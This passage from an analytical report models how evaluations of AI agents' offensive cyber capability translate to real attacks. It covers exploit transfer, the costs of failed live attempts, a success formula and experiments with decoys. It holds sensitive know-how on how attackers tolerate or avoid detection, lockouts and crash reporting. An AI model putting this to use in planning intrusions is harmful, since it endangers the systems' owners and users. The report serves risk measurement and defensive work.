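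Even when the target is a real product, whether a result carries over depends on the test set-up. In one challenge, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. But Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. Against an ordinary browser, an attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox, so the model completed only one step of a full browser attack.

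A flaw that the same model found in a popular open-source database is likely to transfer better. Testers reproduced it across several release lines, including the latest, so an attacker wouldn't need to guess the exact version. The attacker would still need network access to the server.

Smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, are probably among the easiest targets to copy, because their code and current state are usually public. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 12 contracts in a local simulation, with eight tries at each. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking about $35 million in simulated funds. Scoring the best of eight tries makes sense here, because a real attacker could also make all eight in a simulation and use only the best on the live contract.

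An exploit that doesn't transfer unchanged may still save the attacker a lot of work. In an OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to find new flaws in a browser and chain them into a working exploit. Experts then discovered that the test build lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI asked the model to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours, less than half the time it took to create the exploit. Anyone can get an official browser release, so an attacker could do this repair offline.

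This result seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Different levels of effort may explain some of the difference. OpenAI let the model use up to 64 subagents and work for more than a day on a single browser, while Irregular tested it across hundreds of challenges.

### Estimating the transfer rate

A tester can estimate the transfer rate by holding back some copies that the agent never sees. These copies should vary as real targets do, including in their versions, settings, memory layouts and protections. The agent gets one other copy, along with whatever an outsider could learn about the target, and makes as many runs as the budget allows. When it has a verified exploit, the tester freezes the exploit and tries it once on each held-back copy, because a live target may not allow a second try. The estimate is the share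 of held-back copies on which the exploit works.

ExploitBench partly tests whether an exploit developed on a copy carries over. The agent can modify and rebuild its own copy of V8, but the grader runs the exploit on untouched builds. It runs three rounds with different memory layouts and gives credit only if all three succeed, so an exploit that relies on a memory position observed in an earlier run will fail. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that this rule gives too little credit to exploits that work only some of the time.

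The rule can also be too generous, because the agent may submit as often as it likes and keeps credit for any exploit that passes once. An exploit that works two times in three has about a 30% chance of passing all three rounds, but about an 83% chance of doing so at least once in five submissions. A transfer test should therefore give the agent no feedback from the held-back copies. Cheng and colleagues point out that a real attacker may have only one attempt, which makes stable exploits more valuable. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview wrote a nearly deterministic exploit, while the publicly known ones had depended on chance. A score that records only whether an exploit ever worked would not reflect this improvement.

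ExploitBench varies the memory layout but not the version or settings, so a tester has to vary those too, in realistic proportions. Suppose an exploit works on every copy of version A and no copy of version B. A tester with ten copies of each would report a transfer rate of 50%, but if 80% of real devices run version A, the right figure is 80%. Testing only a few copies also leaves the rate uncertain. If an exploit works on 14 of 20 copies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Trying ten exploits for the same flaw on those 20 copies wouldn't amount to 200 independent tests, because the exploits are likely to fail on the same copies.

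Holding back copies doesn't help much if the model already knows the answers from its training. GPT-6 Astra gets the full score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw named in its instructions, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. An up-to-date target might not have the second flaw. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. On this version, GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

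After the first-try test, the tester can give the agent one of the copies on which its exploit failed and measure the cost of repairing the exploit, as OpenAI did with the browser. The tester can then report both the share of exploits that transfer unchanged and the cost of adapting the rest. That repair cost applies only if the attacker can learn how the target differs before using the exploit. Otherwise, the attacker finds out through a failed attempt on the live system.

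## What a failed attempt on a live system costs the attacker

When an exploit fails on a copy, the attacker only has to run it again. On a live target, the same failure can also alert the defenders, crash the service, lock an account or end access that the attacker already had. The loss can be as small as a ten-second delay or as large as an exploit becoming useless against almost everyone who runs the software.

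### Detection

An exploit often forces a program into a state its developers never planned for. If the exploit gets a detail wrong, the program may crash. Operating systems keep records of crashes, and some also send reports to the software's maker, which uses them to find and fix bugs. A failed attack can therefore draw the attention of people who know the software far better than the victim does, even if the victim saw only a restart.

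Virus Bulletin's *Windows Error Reporting used to discover new attacks* (2014) describes how the security company Websense searched Windows crash reports for the distinctive traces that failed attacks leave. Websense looked for failed attempts to exploit one Internet Explorer flaw and found several new targeted attacks, including one on a mobile network operator.

Crash logs can also expose the method. Jenkins (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, explains that another Google team had received logs of kernel panics, which are crashes of the operating system's core, from an exploit that attackers were already using. The logs prompted a search that found six flaws in two and a half months, all in one driver, the software that lets the operating system use a Qualcomm chip. The search deprived attackers of at least one flaw they were already exploiting and any others they were keeping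 in reserve.

According to TechTarget's *High severity Qualcomm zero day vulnerability under attack*, researchers from Google and Amnesty International reported the exploited flaw to Qualcomm on July 29, 2024, and Qualcomm began notifying its customers on September 2. The attackers' exploit may well have kept working for those five weeks, and for longer on devices whose owners were slow to update.

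The more an attacker uses an exploit, the more likely it is to be exposed. If an exploit crashes one target in twenty, an attacker who uses it once will probably cause no crash, but one who uses it on 1,000 targets will cause about 50. A software maker that collects reports of all those crashes may spot a pattern that no single victim could. Anyone who wants to keep an exploit secret therefore has a reason to care about its failure rate, even when each failure looks trivial.

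### Crashes

A crash also hinders the attacker directly, who can't use the service while it's down and loses anything placed in its memory when it restarts. Some systems also can't fail safely. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* reports a student pilot by Ho in which one AI agent's run left a simulated water-treatment plant passing only 17% of its availability checks.

A well-known case of crashes giving attackers away involves BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote desktop service of older Windows versions that let an outsider run code on a machine without logging in. Microsoft released a fix on May 14, 2019. On September 6, an exploit for it appeared in Metasploit, a toolkit for security testers that criminals use too. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) reports that, starting that day, crashes of the remote desktop service rose from 10 to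 100 a day. Some of these crashes may have come from legitimate tests, so the rise alone didn't prove that criminals were using the exploit.

Stronger evidence came from security researcher Kevin Beaumont's network of honeypots, which are decoy machines that nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) quotes him as saying that the honeypots exposed only the port for remote desktop connections, which left few other explanations for a crash.

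One of Beaumont's honeypots crashed and rebooted on October 23. All but one of the others followed, with increasing regularity, according to his account, quoted by Tech Monitor. He realised that attackers were causing the crashes only on November 2, ten days after the first one, when a problem with the bill for his logging service led him to look at the data.

The crashes exposed the attack on the affected machines and gave investigators evidence of a wider campaign. Kryptos Logic examined a crash dump, a saved portion of a machine's memory, and concluded that someone was attempting mass exploitation. Microsoft confirmed that the Metasploit exploit had caused the crashes. Where the exploit worked, the attackers installed a coin miner, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. Their software contacted the same control servers as a coin-mining campaign from September,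 so Microsoft concluded that the same attackers were probably behind both.

The failures seem to have done the attackers little harm. The exploit and the fix were already public, so the attackers had no secret to lose. A crashed machine rebooted and was presumably still vulnerable. The investigation did expose the attackers' servers and link their campaigns, but a criminal scanning the internet for unpatched machines can tolerate many crashes, unlike a spy with a zero-day and one important target. Microsoft also warned that attackers can exploit BlueKeep without leaving obvious traces, which suggests that the failures were easier to see than the successes.

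### Account lockouts

A wrong password usually leaves the rest of the system running normally, but a login service can count wrong guesses and block further attempts. The US standards institute, NIST, sets such limits for federal agencies in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current revision of SP 800-63B.

Where the NIST guidelines call for a limit, the general rule is that a service must allow at most 100 consecutive failures with one authenticator on one account. An authenticator is whatever a user logs in with, such as a password or a device that generates codes. After reaching the limit, the service must disable the authenticator, and the user has to link it to the account again before using it. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the chance of a lucky guess and the trouble of recovering accounts. A hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance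 of including the right one, but a hundred guesses could be enough to find a common password.

The maximum is 100, and agencies can set a lower limit. Some authenticators have lower limits already. A user who unlocks a login key with a PIN can enter it wrong at most 10 times in a row. For fingerprints and faces, the guidelines allow 5 consecutive failures, then require a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try. Biometric login ends after 50 failures. Systems that can detect fakes, such as a photograph or a moulded fingerprint, may allow 10 failures before the delays begin and 100 before biometric login ends.

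These numbers can determine whether a test result applies to a real system. An agent that guesses a password on its thirty-first attempt would get in under a limit of 100 but not under a limit of 10, and a test with no limit would record a success. The limit also applies to each account separately, so an attacker who needs one particular person's account gets far fewer guesses than one who would settle for any account in a large organisation.

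Strict lockouts let anyone lock a user out by deliberately failing to log in. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces another NIST security requirement, explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary for this reason. The organisation can instead delay the next login prompt, notify an administrator, or keep the account locked until an administrator releases it. A temporary lock delays the attacker, but a notification could set them back much more because it alerts someone to a possible attack.

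### Lost access

The attacker can also lose access gained in earlier steps. A closed session is the mildest case, because the attacker can open another if the password or flaw still works. If the defender revokes the stolen credentials, the attacker needs new ones. Patching the flaw permanently closes that way in, although a patch alone doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

In 2008, attackers lost an exploit that worked on fully updated Windows machines, partly because some of their attempts failed. In an interview published by the security company LevelBlue, a member of the response effort recalls that a Microsoft team had developed a way to find unknown flaws from crash reports. The team used it to track crashes from unstable attempts to exploit a flaw that became known as MS08-067. Microsoft's malware analysts then searched their huge collection and found very few samples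 that used the flaw, so the exploit was still rare even though its failures had caused enough crashes to be noticed.

Microsoft's *More detail about MS08-067, the out-of-band netapi32.dll security update* (2008) announced the fix on October 23, outside its usual monthly schedule, because of the targeted attacks. The exploit no longer worked on any machine that installed the update, including machines the attackers had never tried. A failure that leads to a patch is the most damaging kind for the owner of a zero-day. But the damage depends on people installing the update, and BlueKeep still threatened unpatched machines almost six months after its fix came out.

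An attacker generally loses more by failing late in an attack than by failing early. In the hypothetical theft of customer records, an attacker who fails at the company's gateway may lose only that attempt. But an attacker might get past the gateway, gain administrator rights and recover some passwords, then set off an alarm on the way to the database server. The company can disconnect the first machine, reset the passwords and update the gateway, which undoes most of the attacker's progress. The exploit might still work against other companies, but the attacker would have to start again with this one.

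A score for each step doesn't include what an attacker loses when an attempt fails. Even if an agent succeeds at lateral movement in half its attempts, a real attacker who fails may have to repeat several other steps before trying again.

### Thousands of failures at little cost

An attacker can also lose very little when an attempt on a live system fails. Many servers start a new copy of a program as soon as the old one crashes, to keep the service available. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) showed that this can give an attacker "potentially infinite tries (until detected)".

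Blind return-oriented programming lets an attacker build an exploit for a program without having a copy of it. The attacker needs to know how to trigger a certain type of memory flaw, and then learns a little about the program from whether each request crashes it. This information stays useful only if the program restarts with the relevant parts of its memory in the same places. The researchers who developed the attack automated it and tried it on three servers.

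| Target | Requests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A small test server whose code a colleague kept secret | 1,950 | 5 minutes |
| The MySQL database with a flawed encryption library | 3,851 | 20 minutes |
| The nginx web server | 2,401 | 1 minute |

The attacker searched entirely on the running server and learned mainly from its crashes. Bittau and colleagues accept that the attack is noisy, since nginx, for example, logs every crash. They argue that a fast enough attacker may finish before anyone responds, which is plausible when the attack takes one minute.

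The researchers applied the method only to a simple type of memory flaw, and it doesn't work if the server fully rearranges its memory after each crash. They ran it against their own test servers, with no security team defending them. Their results show that an attack can survive thousands of live failures, but not how often it would.

In 2024, the security company Qualys found a flaw in OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The flaw could give an outsider full control of a server without a password. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) reports that the exploit depended on timing, and that getting the timing right took about 10,000 tries on average on each of three versions of OpenSSH.

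All three versions took the same 10,000 tries, but the time depended on how many connections the server accepted. The oldest version accepted only 10 in ten minutes, so the tries took about a week. The next accepted 10 in two minutes, so they took one to two days. The newest accepted 100 in two minutes, so they took three to four hours. On that version the exploit also had to guess a memory address and was right only half the time, so a full success took six to eight hours on average.

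That is roughly one success in 20,000 tries. In the laboratory, this exploit still took control of the server within a working day, though someone who assumed that a live target allows only one attempt would have dismissed it.

Qualys ran the tests on 32-bit virtual machines over a mostly stable network. OpenSSH's release notes, *release 9.8* (2024), say that exploiting 64-bit systems was probably possible but that nobody had demonstrated it at the time. According to Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024), the attempts fill the server's log with messages about logins that timed out. An administrator who checked the log during those six to eight hours could have stopped the attack, but many server logs go unchecked for longer than that.

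### Rationing retries on purpose

Designers can make each failure a bigger setback without knowing who is attacking. Bittau and colleagues discuss rearranging the program's memory after every crash, which makes earlier discoveries useless, and delaying the restart. They estimate that with a 30-second delay, a version of their nginx attack that needed only 1,000 requests would take about eight hours. They point out that an overnight attack on a small site might still go unnoticed. A delay also lets anyone who can crash the service keep it offline.

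Apple used both methods in iOS 14, for the services that process iMessages. An iPhone processes a message as soon as it arrives, so a malicious message can crash the service without the owner touching the phone. Groß (2021), another Project Zero researcher, measured the restart delays by installing a test program that recorded the time and then crashed. The system restarted it every ten seconds under normal settings. With the new setting, the delay was ten seconds for the first few restarts, then doubled after each crash until it reached 20 minutes.

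An attacker who crashes the service on every attempt would get 14 attempts in two hours under the new schedule, instead of about 720. A hundred attempts would take more than 30 hours, up from about 17 minutes. Groß estimates that an exploit relying on repeated crashes would take between several hours and half a day instead of a few minutes.

If an attack crashes the service while probing a large block of shared system code, the phone also changes that block's position. Attackers had been able to find the position with about 20 messages, but moving the block makes what they learned from earlier crashes useless. The phone also appears to report such crashes to Apple's servers. Groß couldn't tell what Apple does with the reports, but he notes that they would give the company a fairly clear signal of an attack by repeated guessing.

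The OpenSSH release that fixed the regreSSHion flaw also introduced limits on retries. By default, the server now penalises any network address that repeatedly fails to log in, repeatedly connects without finishing a login, or crashes the server. It can refuse connections from that address for a period such as 30 seconds, and the penalty grows with repeated offences. Unlike Apple's delay, this leaves the service running for everyone else, though it may also block innocent users who share an address with the attacker. How much it slows an attack depends partly on how many addresses the attacker controls.

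If a tester's server restarts instantly and never blocks the agent, then within a two-hour limit the agent can make hundreds of attempts that a protected service would have refused.

### Counting the tries a live target allows

An attacker can sometimes try a step thousands of times on a live target. The number of tries depends on whether a failure changes the target, whether anyone notices it and whether anyone acts on it. Before OpenSSH 9.8, a failed regreSSHion attempt normally left the server unchanged and added a line to a log, so it did almost nothing to hinder the attacker unless an administrator read the log and responded. Lockouts don't depend on anyone noticing, because the login service applies them automatically. Beaumont's honeypots recorded their own crashes from the first day, but this didn't harm the attackers until he understood the records.

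It's hard to say how often a failed live attempt ends an attack. The incidents we know about are mostly ones that somebody noticed, so they probably make live attempts look riskier than they are. The laboratory results make them look safer than they are, since nobody was defending the machines. The intrusion at Hugging Face falls somewhere in between, because the company did detect it, but only after thousands of useless actions. Experiments that confront AI agents with alerts and defenders give more direct evidence.

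The table below gives the usual consequences of each kind of failure.

| Failure | What it ends | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| The service crashes and restarts in the same state | The attempt | Fully, often within seconds |
| The service crashes and restarts late or with a new memory layout | The attempt, and sometimes the value of earlier discoveries | The attacker can retry, but more slowly or with less information |
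| The account locks | Further attempts on that account | Often reverses automatically, but may need the user or an administrator |
| The session closes | The access | Easily, if the way in still works |
| The defender revokes credentials | The access | Only with new credentials or another way in |
| The target's owner detects the attack and responds | The access, and often the target | With difficulty, since the owner may fix the flaw and watch for a return |
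| The software's maker discovers the flaw | The exploit everywhere, as users install the fix | Not at all on updated machines, though others can stay vulnerable for months |

A crash followed by an identical restart does the attacker no harm if nobody responds to it, but detection followed by a competent response usually ends the attack. Delays and temporary lockouts let the attack continue but reduce the number of attempts that fit into the time available. The newest OpenSSH server in Qualys's tests accepted 3,000 tries an hour, so an exploit that works once in 20,000 tries would need about seven hours on average. iOS 14 allows at most three tries an hour once its restart delay reaches 20 minutes, and at that speed an exploit with the same success rate would need about nine months on average.

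## How to calculate success when a failure can end the attack

Pass@k allows for only two outcomes, a success or a failure that leaves the attacker free to try again. An attempt on a live target can also fail in a way that ends the attack. Let p be the chance that a live attempt succeeds and q the chance of such a terminal failure. The chance of a harmless failure is then 1 − p − q. Assume for now that p and q stay constant and that the attacker makes at most k attempts.

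### Deriving the formula

To succeed on the third attempt, the attacker has to fail harmlessly twice and then succeed, which has a chance of (1 − p − q)² × p. In the same way, the chance of succeeding on attempt number j is (1 − p − q)^(j−1) × p. An attacker can have a first success only once, so we can add these chances for every attempt from 1 to k. They form a geometric series, and the sum is

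success within k attempts = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^k]

The part in square brackets is the chance that a success or a terminal failure occurs within k attempts. The fraction p/(p + q) is the chance that the first of these to occur is a success. Harmless failures don't appear in the fraction because they only lead to another attempt.

The dice game craps works the same way. To win, a player who has rolled a 4 must roll another 4 before rolling a 7. Of the 36 ways two dice can land, three make a 4 and six make a 7. On the other 27, the player rolls again. The chance of winning is therefore 3 in 9, or one in three, however many rolls it takes.

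Two familiar rules are the extreme cases of this formula. If q is zero, it becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k for a known success rate. If every failure ends the attack, q equals 1 − p and the result is p, however large k is. Wei and colleagues apply this second rule to any target that retains traces of earlier attempts.

An attempt can also succeed and set off an alarm. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) gives each attack step the same three outcomes and counts a success only if nobody detects it. It multiplies the raw chance of success by the chance of avoiding detection, assuming the two are independent. If 5% of attempts would work and defenders catch 10% of all attempts, p is 4.5%. Counting only undetected successes is reasonable for an intruder who needs to stay for weeks, but too strict for one who can copy a single file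 and leave before anyone responds.

### An attempt that works one time in twenty

Suppose each live attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attacker is willing to make 50 of them.

| Chance that an attempt ends the attack (q) | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 50 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 38% | 80% | 83% |
| 10% | 27% | 33% | 33% |
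| 50% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The top row is ordinary pass@k. The last column is the upper limit on the chance of success, p/(p + q), however many attempts are allowed. When q is 10%, an attack lasts fewer than seven attempts on average, so most attacks end well before the 50th try. Allowing 5,000 tries instead of 50 would add only about a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of success, but halving q to 5% would raise it from 33% to 50%.

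The ceiling depends only on the ratio of q to p. If terminal failures are twice as common as successes, the attacker wins at most one time in three, whether p is 5% or 0.005%. An attack that needs many tries is therefore very sensitive to small risks. The regreSSHion exploit against OpenSSH worked about once in 20,000 tries on the newest version. If each try also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading an administrator to stop the attack, the exploit would succeed at most a third of the time.

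The number of attempts still matters when success and attack-ending failure are both unlikely on any one attempt. With p at 5% and q at 1%, going from 10 attempts to 50 doubles the chance of success. As a rough guide, the attacker reaches about 95% of the maximum chance of success once k reaches 3/(p + q). With p still at 5%, that is 50 attempts when q is 1% and 20 when q is 10%.

Delays between retries reduce k rather than raise q. Apple's restart delays cut the attempts possible in two hours from about 720 to 14. For our attacker, with q at 1%, that would lower the chance of success from 83% to 48%. A strict lockout also limits k. If an account locks for good after the tenth wrong password, the first nine failures are harmless and the tenth ends the attack, so k should be ten and q should cover only the other risks.

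### Searching on a copy first

Now suppose the attacker can do the same search on a local copy, with a reliable checker, and use the result once on the live target. Fifty private runs, each with a 5% chance of success, give a 92% chance of finding an exploit that works on the copy. If 80% of such exploits also work on the live target, the overall chance of success is 92% × 80%, or about 74%.

This is more than twice the 33% chance from searching on a live target with q at 10%. Live search is better only if q is below about 1.5%, when the attacker can avoid the loss in transfer at little risk. The overall chance of success after private runs can't exceed the 80% transfer rate, however many runs the attacker makes.

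A 5% success rate per run on a benchmark can therefore correspond to a 74% or a 9% chance of success, depending on whether the attacker retries offline or against the live target, and on how the target reacts to failed attempts.

### When some targets can't be beaten

So far every target has had the same p. Suppose instead that p is 10% for half of all targets and zero for the other half. The average is still 5%, so a single attempt on a random target works as often as before. But when a failure doesn't end the attack, the chance of succeeding within 50 attempts drops from 92% to about 50%, because retrying never works on the second half.

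The right method is to apply the formula to each kind of target, then average the results. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines pass@k this way for ordinary benchmarks, as the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over problems, each with its own success rate p. On any one problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but the average of that chance over a benchmark usually falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the slower decline is caused by the spread of difficulty, particularly how many problems have a success rate just above zero.

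In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the official fix for each of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel and asked it to write a program that triggered the flaw. With GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent succeeded on 56 flaws in the first round and 52 in the second. If every flaw had been equally hard, it should have succeeded on about 79 in at least one of the two rounds, but it did so on only 63. A third try at the remaining 37 solved one more, and further repeats solved none.

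Extrapolating from the first round would have given about 90 successes after three rounds, but the actual number was 64. Nearly every flaw was either one the agent could usually handle or one it couldn't, at least with those tools and a ten-hour limit.

Differences between targets matter less as failures become more likely to end the attack, because an attacker who gets only one or two tries doesn't have time to find out which kind of target it is. In the half-and-half example, the chance of success within 50 attempts is 45% when q is 1%, compared with 80% if all targets were equally hard. The two figures are 25% and 33% when q is 10%, and 8% and 9% when q is 50%.

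### Several live steps in a row

To calculate the chance that an attack with several live steps succeeds, we multiply the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. With our usual p, a q of 1% and 50 attempts per step, each step has an 80% chance of success, so the chance of completing three steps is about 50%. If q is 10%, that chance falls below 4%.

When an attack has many live steps, each one needs a very high chance of success. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step corporate range, which the model completed in 3 of 10 runs. If all 32 steps were live, an attacker would need about a 98% chance of success on each to finish half the time. Even with unlimited retries, successes at each step would have to be about 46 times as common as failures that end the attack.

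Multiplying the average success rates of each step can underestimate an attack's chance of success, because a company that ignores one alert probably ignores others. Suppose half of all companies are lax, so that each step works 90% of the time, and half are strict, so that each step works 10% of the time. The average per step is 50%, and multiplying three steps gives 12.5%. But the actual success rate is 36.5%, with nearly all the successes at lax companies.

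Lohn's (2025) model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* shows how much a shortcut in this calculation can matter. An attacker has to break several defences, each of which stays broken, and every attempt risks detection, which ends the campaign. In his example there are 15 defences, and each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking one and a 5% chance of being detected. Lohn takes the average number of failures, 285, and calculates the chance of staying undetected through that many attempts as about 1 in 2.2 million.

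But lucky attackers need far fewer attempts than average, and they are the most likely to escape notice. If we apply the formula to each defence separately, q is 4.75% (5% of the 95% of attempts that fail), so the attacker beats each defence undetected about 51% of the time. The chance of beating all fifteen undetected is about 1 in 22,000, a hundred times Lohn's figure. With 100,000 such attackers, the exact calculation gives about a 99% chance that at least one gets through, whereas Lohn finds less than 5%.

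His main conclusion still holds, since each extra defence still cuts the attacker's chances by about half. But getting the risk below 5% would take 22 defences rather than 15.

### When p and q change during the attack

If an attacker learns from harmless failures, like the agent that Wei and colleagues let rewrite its own instructions, p rises from one attempt to the next. A failure can also alert the defender, which raises q. In either case, the closed formula no longer applies, but we can still use the sum behind it, multiplying the chance of reaching each attempt by that attempt's p and adding the results.

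If q stays at 10% but p starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after every harmless failure, the attacker succeeds about 46% of the time instead of 33%. The gain is modest because most attacks end before the attacker has learned much. If p stays at 5% but q starts at 1% and rises by one point after every failure, the chance of success falls from 80% to about 43%. A defender who notices almost nothing at first but becomes more suspicious with each failure can therefore do better than one whose q stays at 5%, against whom the attacker succeeds about 50% of the time.

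These rates of change are invented, and the real ones could be much faster. A single alert that defenders understand well may raise q from near zero to near one. Lohn assumes that once defenders discover an attack, they use their logs to identify which defences the attacker broke, and repair them all. An attacker who returns then has to start from the beginning.

### Where p could come from

A tester can estimate p by counting successes over many tries, but if q is the risk per attempt, p must be the success rate per attempt, not per run. In the Linux kernel experiment, 56 of the 100 first-round runs succeeded, but the agent built and uploaded an average of 7.4 trial programs per run. That is 56 successes in about 740 attempts, or roughly 8% per attempt. Only 6 of the 100 runs worked on the first upload. If an attacker had to do the same work on a live system, where each upload carried a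 risk, a reasonable starting estimate for p would be roughly 6% to 8%, not 56%.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 runs, with its safeguards off. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 74% or higher per run. But each run contains a great many attempts, and a defender could end the run at any of them, so even a success rate near 100% per run doesn't show that q is small.

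Success rates also vary a lot between seemingly identical runs. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same decoy server, which had three deliberately vulnerable services. Each run allowed up to 25 steps. The models are small or dated, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the number of repeats is unusually large.

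| Model | Runs that broke into all three services | 95% confidence interval | What happened in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77–91% | 8 gave up early, 7 reached the step limit |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51–70% | Service outages cut 39 short |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46–65% | 23 reached the step limit, 21 stopped too soon |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 18–34% | 52 stopped too soon, 20 gave up early, 3 reached the step limit |

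Erdem cites a survey that found that most earlier studies ran each model between 1 and 10 times. With ten runs, GPT-4o-mini would usually have scored between 3 and 8, so the same model could look weak or strong.

The Claude figure is a poor measure of the model because Anthropic's servers were overloaded during part of the test and the test software didn't retry the rejected requests. All 58 runs without such an error succeeded, as did 3 of the 42 runs with one. An early draft of the study wrongly described the errors as safety refusals. An attacker whose run stops because of an outage can start another one, so a tester should leave these runs out of p, or at least report them separately.

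Nearly all the other failures happened because the agent stopped too soon or ran out of steps. If nobody noticed the failed run, the attacker could restart the agent, and five runs of the weakest model would give about a 76% chance of full success. If half of all runs alerted someone who shut the attacker out, that chance would be 33%. We can't tell from the study which figure is closer to the truth. It lets us estimate p but not q, because nobody was defending the server and no defender ended any of the 173 incomplete runs.

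Testers also have to check that the successes are real. In *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), AI systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) claimed 132 successes in 360 runs. A manual audit confirmed only 69, so p was 19%, not 37%. Some systems had guessed the answer or applied the wrong test of success.

### Where q could come from

Testers rarely measure q. AISI says its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. The 3 successes in 10 runs on the 32-step range are therefore evidence about p under those conditions, and AISI says it can't be sure the model could attack well-defended systems.

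The most direct way to measure q is to let an agent attack a defended test network and record after each attempt whether it can continue. This takes many attempts when q is small. By the same 3/n rule of thumb used for success rates, showing that q is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a terminal failure, against defences that could realistically have ended the attack.

If the tester lets every attack continue until it succeeds or a failure ends it, the share of attacks that succeed is an estimate of the ceiling, and the tester doesn't have to count the harmless failures. For example, 6 successes and 12 terminal failures give an estimate of 33%, though with so few attacks the true figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 59%.

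Another source is data on security products. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* takes its detection probabilities from a public series of tests in which MITRE imitates known hacking groups and records what each product detects. These tests provide a figure for each technique, but a detection ends an attack only if someone acts on it, so using detection rates as q would overestimate it wherever alerts go unread. It could also underestimate q for an AI agent that makes many more mistakes than MITRE's testers make in their carefully planned attacks.

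Past incidents are weaker evidence, since the failures that nobody noticed are mostly missing from them.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

Because q is usually a guess, a single corrected figure would look more precise than it is. Suppose a tester recorded 10 successes in 200 attempts. The best estimate of p is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%. The tester can then report the chance of success within 50 attempts for several values of q.

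| | q = 0% | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2.4% | 70% | 58% | 19% | 5% |
| p = 5% | 92% | 80% | 33% | 9% |
| p = 9% | 99% | 90% | 47% | 15% |

If the tester has reason to think q is between 1% and 10%, the result is 33% to 80% at the best estimate of p, and 19% to 90% once the uncertainty about p is included. The evidence doesn't support a narrower range. More runs on the same undefended target would narrow the range for p but not for q. The tester should also say where the limits on q came from, and whether the table assumes all targets are equally hard.

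A tester who cannot estimate q can still report the value at which the conclusion would change. In this example, the attacker succeeds more than half the time only if q is below about 5%, and at least one time in ten if q is no more than 45%. A reader who knows how the organisation monitors its systems may be able to say whether q is above or below these values, even without a numerical estimate.

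## How AI attackers perform when alerts, traps and defenders are switched on

Without a measured q, a tester has to guess how much alerts and defenders would reduce an attacker's success. A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence, using traps, alarms or defenders that can react to an AI agent's actions. The most useful ones test the same attacker with a defence off and then on. The drop in success is how much a reader should lower the undefended score, at least for that attacker and defence.

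### Traps an attacker can ignore

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a mock web service that held invented records. Its one deliberate weakness was a debugging page that revealed the real key for exporting them. An AI agent running on a 4-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, had 90 seconds and eight requests to export the records. Its instructions specified which addresses to use. Ghifiardi ran 20 sessions with each of three versions of the debugging page.

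| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals a decoy key that triggers a block | 0 | 19 |

The middle row shows that removing the leak was enough to cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero. The difference between the top and bottom rows is therefore not evidence that the trap worked. In the formula, p was already zero, so q made no difference to the result.

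The experiment shows that an agent can be very likely to take bait placed where it has to look. The agent used the decoy key in 19 of 20 sessions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to nearly 100%. But the experiment doesn't show how much a trap would hinder an attacker who still had a working way in.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to answering that. Ghifiardi left the real leak open and placed decoys elsewhere in the service. A model with 9.7 billion parameters had one session with each of two kinds of decoy. Both times it ignored the decoys, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. In its one session without decoys, it failed because it kept requesting the wrong address. The agent did better with decoys than without them, but single sessions are too few to draw conclusions from.

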